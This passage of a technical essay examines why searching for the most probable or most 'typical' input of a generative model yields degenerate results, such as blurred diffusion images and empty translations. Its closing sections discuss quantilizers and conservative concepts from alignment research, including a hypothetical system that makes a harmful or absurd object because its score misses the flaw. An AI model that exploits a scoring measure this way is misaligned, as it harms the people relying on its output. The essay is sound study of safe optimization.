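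The test also checks only where a point came from, not whether it is a good estimate. In Carpenter's 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, the starting point that stalled the sampler has every parameter at its exact posterior mean.

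## What a search for the most normal input finds

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one sample in 10^424 is less than half the usual distance from the mode. A detector that receives only ordinary inputs may never receive a point that close, but a program that searches for the input with the highest density reaches one quickly. The gradient of the log-density at a point x is −x, so moving by a tenth of the gradient shortens the distance to the mode by 10 per cent, and seven such steps more than halve it.

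Drawing many samples and keeping the densest is a much weaker search. The best of a million samples would have a log-likelihood about 4.7 standard deviations above the average, while the mode is 39 above. So how much the inner region matters depends on whether something pushes inputs towards a high score, as programs that design objects, translate sentences or try to fool a detector often do.

### The densest images of a diffusion model

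Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a search of this kind for diffusion models. At each denoising step, an ordinary random sampler moves the image in a direction computed by the network and then adds a little fresh noise. The high-density sampler changes the later steps:

1. Run an ordinary sampler until the image reaches a chosen noise level.
2. From then on, keep moving in the direction the random sampler would take, but add no fresh noise.

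For Gaussian data, the second stage leads to the most probable clean image given the noisy one. Suppose the clean data x₀ follow a standard Gaussian and the noisy image is x_t = α·x₀ + σ·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α² + σ² = 1. The sampler ends at α·x_t, which is about α√d from the centre. If it starts from almost pure noise, α is close to 0 and it ends near the mode. If half the variance is noise, α is about 0.71 and the result is as far inside the shell as the midpoint of a straight path between two latents.

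For other data, the method is approximate. An exact search would need higher derivatives of the log-density, and Karczewski and colleagues estimate that, for a CIFAR-10 image, each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as running the network once.

The approximation still finds extremely dense images. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its output with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. At every noise level they tried, none of the 512 had a higher likelihood given that noisy image. The table shows the average surprise for several models, in bits per pixel value, with the high-density setting that lowered it most. (These figures come from densities, so they can be negative.)

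| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples | Gap, in standard deviations of ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 0.24 | 10 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.74 | 7 |
| Faces, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 | 12 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 | 8 |

A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values, so the gap for faces means that the high-density images typically have about 10^297,000 times the density of ordinary samples.

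None of these images would pass for a photograph. The second stage tended to produce blank images when it started at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate level, and blurred pictures at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved similarly, even when every prompt began with "A photo of".

For faces and churches, the blurred pictures were denser than the cartoons. This is a sign that the search is rough, because the cartoons started from more noise, which leaves more freedom to choose the final image and should, if anything, allow a higher density. The densest images these models allow may look different from both.

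Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces directly. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Images with higher likelihoods had smaller PNG files, with a correlation of −0.97 between likelihood and file size. This figure comes from 1,344 images, 192 at each of seven levels of blur, including no blur. Because most of these images were blurred, the correlation is probably lower among unaltered photographs.

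In a follow-up, *Devil is in the Details* (2025), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg found a correlation of up to 84 per cent between surprise and PNG size for a model of 512×512 ImageNet pictures. The correlation was strongest when they measured the density of partly noisy images. Kamkari and colleagues' measure of local intrinsic dimension reached only 29 per cent on the same test.

### Simplicity and the network

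The models may have learned that plain pictures are common. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by removing the plain pictures from the training data. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by density, retrained on the tenth with the lowest density, and then retrained on a single busy, complex image, which was the lowest-ranked one for all three kinds of model they retrained.

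Models trained on a single image still assigned higher density to simple images. For iGPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, the rankings of test images before and after training on one image had a correlation of about 0.95 (1 would mean identical rankings). For Glow, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. One complex photograph provides no evidence that plain images are common, so at least part of this pattern must come from the network's design or the way it learns.

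DINOv2, which learns features of images rather than generating them, was an exception and ranked CIFAR-10 images in an order almost unrelated to those of the generative models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of the images, since DINOv2 trained on much larger ones.

The retrained models give a reason for caution about searching for the most normal input. If the search finds the same kind of image whatever the training data, we learn little from it about what normal data look like. This does not show that fully trained models are wrong to rank plain photographs highly.

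### Aiming for less than the maximum

Karczewski and colleagues use density to control the amount of detail in images, rather than maximizing density. The images degrade only when their density is far outside the usual range, turning into sketches and blurs at very high densities and broken pictures at very low ones.

Their method, density guidance, adds a push along the gradient of the log-density at each step, just large enough to make the density change at a chosen rate. One way to choose the rate is to keep the image at a fixed percentile of density among images at the same noise level. An image meant to end up denser than 90 per cent of samples, for example, stays at the 90th percentile throughout. This keeps the network's inputs similar to those it was trained on.

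The right target density depends on what the image shows. In an ImageNet model, log-likelihoods are distributed quite differently for foxes and whistles, so a density that is ordinary for one may be unusual for the other. A single typical value for the whole collection would not be a good target for either.

Some researchers do want the mode. In image restoration, a program tries to recover the original picture from a damaged one. *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025) defends looking for the most probable original because it is the most plausible answer, and reports good results on several restoration tasks. The damaged picture rules out most of the blank and cartoon-like images that an unrestricted search would find, but it does not rule out all smoothing. The high-density sampler also starts from a damaged picture, one with noise added, and it returned blurred images even when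 there was little noise.

### The empty translation

A search for the most probable text can go wrong in the same way, even though text has no volume. A translation model gives a probability to each possible next word and to a marker that ends the sentence. Programs usually use beam search to look for a probable translation, extending a handful of the best partial translations and dropping the rest.

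In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence under a neural translation model. Adding a word never raises a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8 per cent of the English-to-German test sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search.

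A translation model can easily make the empty string more probable than a good translation. Suppose a good translation has 25 words and the model assigns each a probability of one half. The whole translation then has a probability of 2^−25, or about 3 in 100 million. If the model assigns a probability of one in a million to ending the sentence immediately, the empty string is about 30 times as probable as the good translation. Random sampling would still produce the empty string only about once in a million draws.

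Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed empty translations on the use of the mode rather than on the model that gives them some probability. They found that random samples from translation models reproduced the statistics of real translations well, including their lengths, while the output of beam search differed more. Even the most probable translations had so little probability that Eikema and Aziz considered the mode essentially arbitrary.

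Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel point out in *MAP's not Dead Yet* (2023) that even a perfect model could have this problem, because real training data contain mistakes. If one in 100,000 training sentences has a blank translation, an accurate model should give the blank about that probability, which is still far higher than the probability of any particular 25-word sentence. As in the thin-sheet example, a rare but very uniform kind of data outranks common, varied kinds.

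Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact modes of several versions of LLaMA-7B, a larger, general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters, and still found degenerate ones. When they searched only among outputs of a given length, the modes were more fluent and relevant. Lu and colleagues also report that strings with high likelihood under autoregressive language models tend to be repetitive or have little meaning.

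LLaMA-7B is small by 2026 standards, and its results may not carry over to current chat models. Developers train chat models further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so the models' probabilities no longer describe how often a text occurs. Many people get sensible answers from these models by having them pick the most probable word at every step. But, as with WaveNet's audio, this need not give the most probable answer, and a question usually narrows the range of reasonable answers much more than "write something normal" does. Finding the exact mode of a very large model also takes a lot of computation.

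Locally typical sampling, by Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), applies the typical-set idea to each word:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's distribution over the next word.
2. Rank the possible words by how close their surprise is to that entropy.
3. Keep the top-ranked words until their total probability reaches a chosen share.
4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its probability.

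Meister and colleagues tested this on writing stories and summarizing articles. The text was competitive in quality with text from other sampling methods and had fewer degenerate repetitions. Because the rule applies at every word, one very surprising word cannot offset a long run of predictable ones, as it could if the rule applied only to the text's total surprise.

The rule can also exclude the most probable word. Suppose one word has a probability of 40 per cent and a hundred others have 0.6 per cent each. The entropy is 4.96 bits. The common word has a surprise of 1.32 bits, and each rare word has 7.38, which is closer to the entropy. A sampler that keeps the words closest to the entropy until they make up half of the total probability would choose only among rare words, although real text would contain the common one 40 per cent of the time.

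### A perfect typicality score

Locally typical sampling still chooses at random. If a program instead searches for the input with the best typicality score, it can find something as odd as the mode.

Consider the vector (1, 1, …, 1) under a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. The surprise of any point is

(d/2) · log(2π) + r²/2,

where r is its distance from the centre. Here r² = d, so the surprise is (d/2) · log(2π) + d/2. The entropy of the Gaussian is exactly the same. The vector therefore has a perfect typicality score, better than almost any real sample, whose surprise would differ from the entropy by about √(d/2).

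As an image, this vector is a uniform grey, slightly lighter than the grey at the mode. Neither looks like static. Stable Diffusion failed to produce a proper image when Bodin and colleagues gave it a vector like this.

Any picture other than the mode, such as a drawing of a face or a page of text, also gets a perfect typicality score if someone adjusts its contrast until r² = d. The score constrains only r² and leaves the other d − 1 dimensions free.

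This freedom matters most when the search has a second goal. Suppose a program maximizes a property that is a weighted sum of the coordinates, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over samples. In 3,072 dimensions, the high-density region that holds 95 per cent of samples is a ball of radius 56.6. The program can go to the edge of that ball in the direction that increases the property fastest, where the property is 56.6 standard deviations above its mean. A typical set that leaves out the 2.5 per cent of samples closest to the center and the 2.5 per cent farthest from it has an outer radius of 56.8, so the program can reach 56.8 standard deviations there. Both results count as normal under their respective definitions, though no sample would ever have so much of the property.

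If the property is average brightness, the program arrives at a multiple of the all-ones vector, which is an image whose pixels all have the same value. Zhang and colleagues proved that any single score fails to detect some abnormal inputs, and finding those inputs can help an optimizer meet a second goal.

### Choosing among samples

The simplest fix is to sample from the distribution instead of maximizing. A sample from the right distribution has ordinary values of nearly every property, including ones nobody thought to measure. But a single random sample may be poor, and someone who wants a good translation or a strong design will want to choose among candidates.

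Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. This favours the centre of the distribution but can only return a translation that was drawn. In the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the sample closest on average to the others would be roughly the one nearest the centre. Even with a thousand samples, it would be about 53 from the centre, compared with the usual 55.4. If the method could return any point, it would return the centre itself.

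Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a more general rule in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of options, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by a score, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1/1,000, the weighted property above averages 3.4 standard deviations instead of 56.6.

A quantilizer chooses each option with at most 1/q times its original probability, because it spreads the same total probability over a fraction q of the options. Harmful options can therefore become at most 1/q times as common. If one in a million options is dangerous for a reason the score doesn't measure, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 chooses a dangerous one at most one time in a thousand. A maximizer has no such limit and might choose one every time. Picking the best of N samples has a similar limit, with N in place of 1/q.

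The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the model that supplies the samples produces dangerous options one time in a hundred, setting q = 1/1,000 guarantees nothing. A small q also weakens the bound and requires more computation, since finding the best thousandth takes about a thousand samples. For a video model that needs three minutes per sample, that is 50 hours. Some useful outcomes are so rare that no practical number of samples would contain one.

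### Several statistics at once

One reason to search a generative model's latents is to find rare outcomes. A diffusion model that adds no randomness during sampling always turns the same initial noise into the same output. In noise optimization, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the output's score on some criterion, such as how well a picture matches a description. The network does not change, so the output should stay realistic as long as the noise still looks Gaussian.

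*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to look for accidents in the output of video world models, which predict what a robot or car would see after a given series of actions. An ordinary prediction may show a robot emptying a bag neatly when the contents could also spill. STRESSDREAM takes a description such as "the coffee beans spill" and adjusts the noise until a second network, which can evaluate videos, rates the video as more likely to show it.

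The noise in Seo and colleagues' driving model has 921,600 values, so a search can depart from typical Gaussian noise in many ways. Earlier methods often controlled only the norm of the noise vector, and several reports found that sufficient. Seo and colleagues found that it was not enough for video models, and they penalize departures from Gaussian noise in three ways.

- Length: the distance of the noise vector from the origin should be close to √D, where D is the number of values.
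- Isotropy: after the program shuffles the values and cuts them into short blocks, different positions in the blocks should be uncorrelated and have an average square of 1.
- Spectrum: slow and fast variations across the image should have equal power.

The all-ones vector passes the length test perfectly but fails the others. Its isotropy penalty is k − 1, where k is the number of values in each block. The average penalty for Gaussian noise is (k + 1)/m, where m is the number of blocks and is usually very large. All of the vector's power is also at frequency zero.

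The next table shows the results of the three tests on some other vectors, and of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Bodin and colleagues used to compare the values with a bell curve.

| Noise vector | Length | Isotropy | Spectrum | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (the mode) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| All ones | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Gaussian values, sorted by size | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
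| Random signs, each +1 or −1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The sorted values pass the isotropy test because shuffling destroys their order. The test therefore mainly checks that the values average about zero and have the right size, and the spectrum test is needed to find patterns.

The random signs pass all three of STRESSDREAM's tests, although Gaussian noise would never consist only of 1s and −1s. This may be harmless, because the weighted sums in a network's first layer would follow almost the same bell curve as they would with Gaussian noise. Which statistics matter depends on the network. Checking a few more brings the test closer to strong typicality, but it can never check them all.

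The penalties did help in experiments. In a simulation of a simple car whose steering sometimes reversed, removing them made the method predict accidents that could not happen. With the driving model, removing them made the videos look worse and match the descriptions less well. In tests on robot arms, the full method detected 94 per cent of possible failures, compared with 54 per cent for random sampling. When Seo and colleagues used the results to retrain a robot's controller, its success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent.

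Seo and colleagues also tried to make the driving model show collisions before it had trained on any, but it could not, even with optimized noise. This is encouraging because it suggests that the method finds events that are possible under the model instead of forcing them. But the model can be wrong about what is possible, and Seo and colleagues warn that the search may raise the judging network's score without meaningfully changing the video.

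The penalties have another weakness as a definition of normal noise. They are zero only for vectors that match the expected statistics exactly, which real noise never does. For example, the squared difference between a Gaussian vector's length and √D averages about 0.5. A program that drove every penalty to zero would make the noise more regular than a real sample. It would be safer to stop reducing each penalty once its statistic was within its usual range.

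### Conservative concepts

The same problem appears in work on keeping powerful AI systems from carrying out instructions in harmful ways. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver, by which they would mean a fairly average one. A system that looked for the cheapest object its classifier would accept as a screwdriver might make an extremely tiny one.

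One research problem is how to train a system to learn conservative concepts, which leave out unusual examples even if that means leaving out some genuine ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an article on the website Arbital, describes the aim as a boundary that is simple and lets in as few things as possible. In his example, someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that some even numbers do not. "Odd numbers" would fit, but "odd primes" is more conservative. He also discusses a system that makes burritos. If none of its training examples was poisonous, it has no example showing that a poisonous burrito doesn't count.

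The high-density definition comes closest to Yudkowsky's description, because no smaller region holds the same share of the examples. It works well if a few meaningful measurements describe the object. Suppose each screwdriver is a list of ten roughly Gaussian lengths and widths. The densest point is then a screwdriver of average proportions, which is what Taylor and colleagues want. A typical set narrow enough to leave out the average would exclude the best design.

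Now suppose we represent each screwdriver by a scan of its surface with a million values. The scan with the highest probability density might be impossibly smooth, or hardly resemble a screwdriver at all, like the blank images from diffusion models. Scans in a typical set would have the usual total irregularity, but a perfectly smooth handle with one enormous spike could also have that total.

Tightening the definition to accept fewer genuine examples doesn't solve this, because the mode is the last point to leave a shrinking high-density region, and the all-ones vector is among the last to leave a shrinking typical set.

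Neither definition rules out a poisonous burrito if the measurements don't cover poison. Its size, weight and colour can all be ordinary, and a search for the cheapest acceptable burrito might select it because a contaminated ingredient costs less.

Both definitions are much safer as filters on samples than as targets for a search. Suppose a system draws designs from a good model of real screwdrivers, discards those that fail a test of normality, and makes one of the rest at random. If the test accepts 90 per cent of the designs, a hidden flaw can be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as common among the accepted designs as in the model. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with q = 0.9, and it holds whether the test uses density, typicality or several statistics. A search for the cheapest design that passes the same test lacks this guarantee because it may return a design that the model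 would never have produced.
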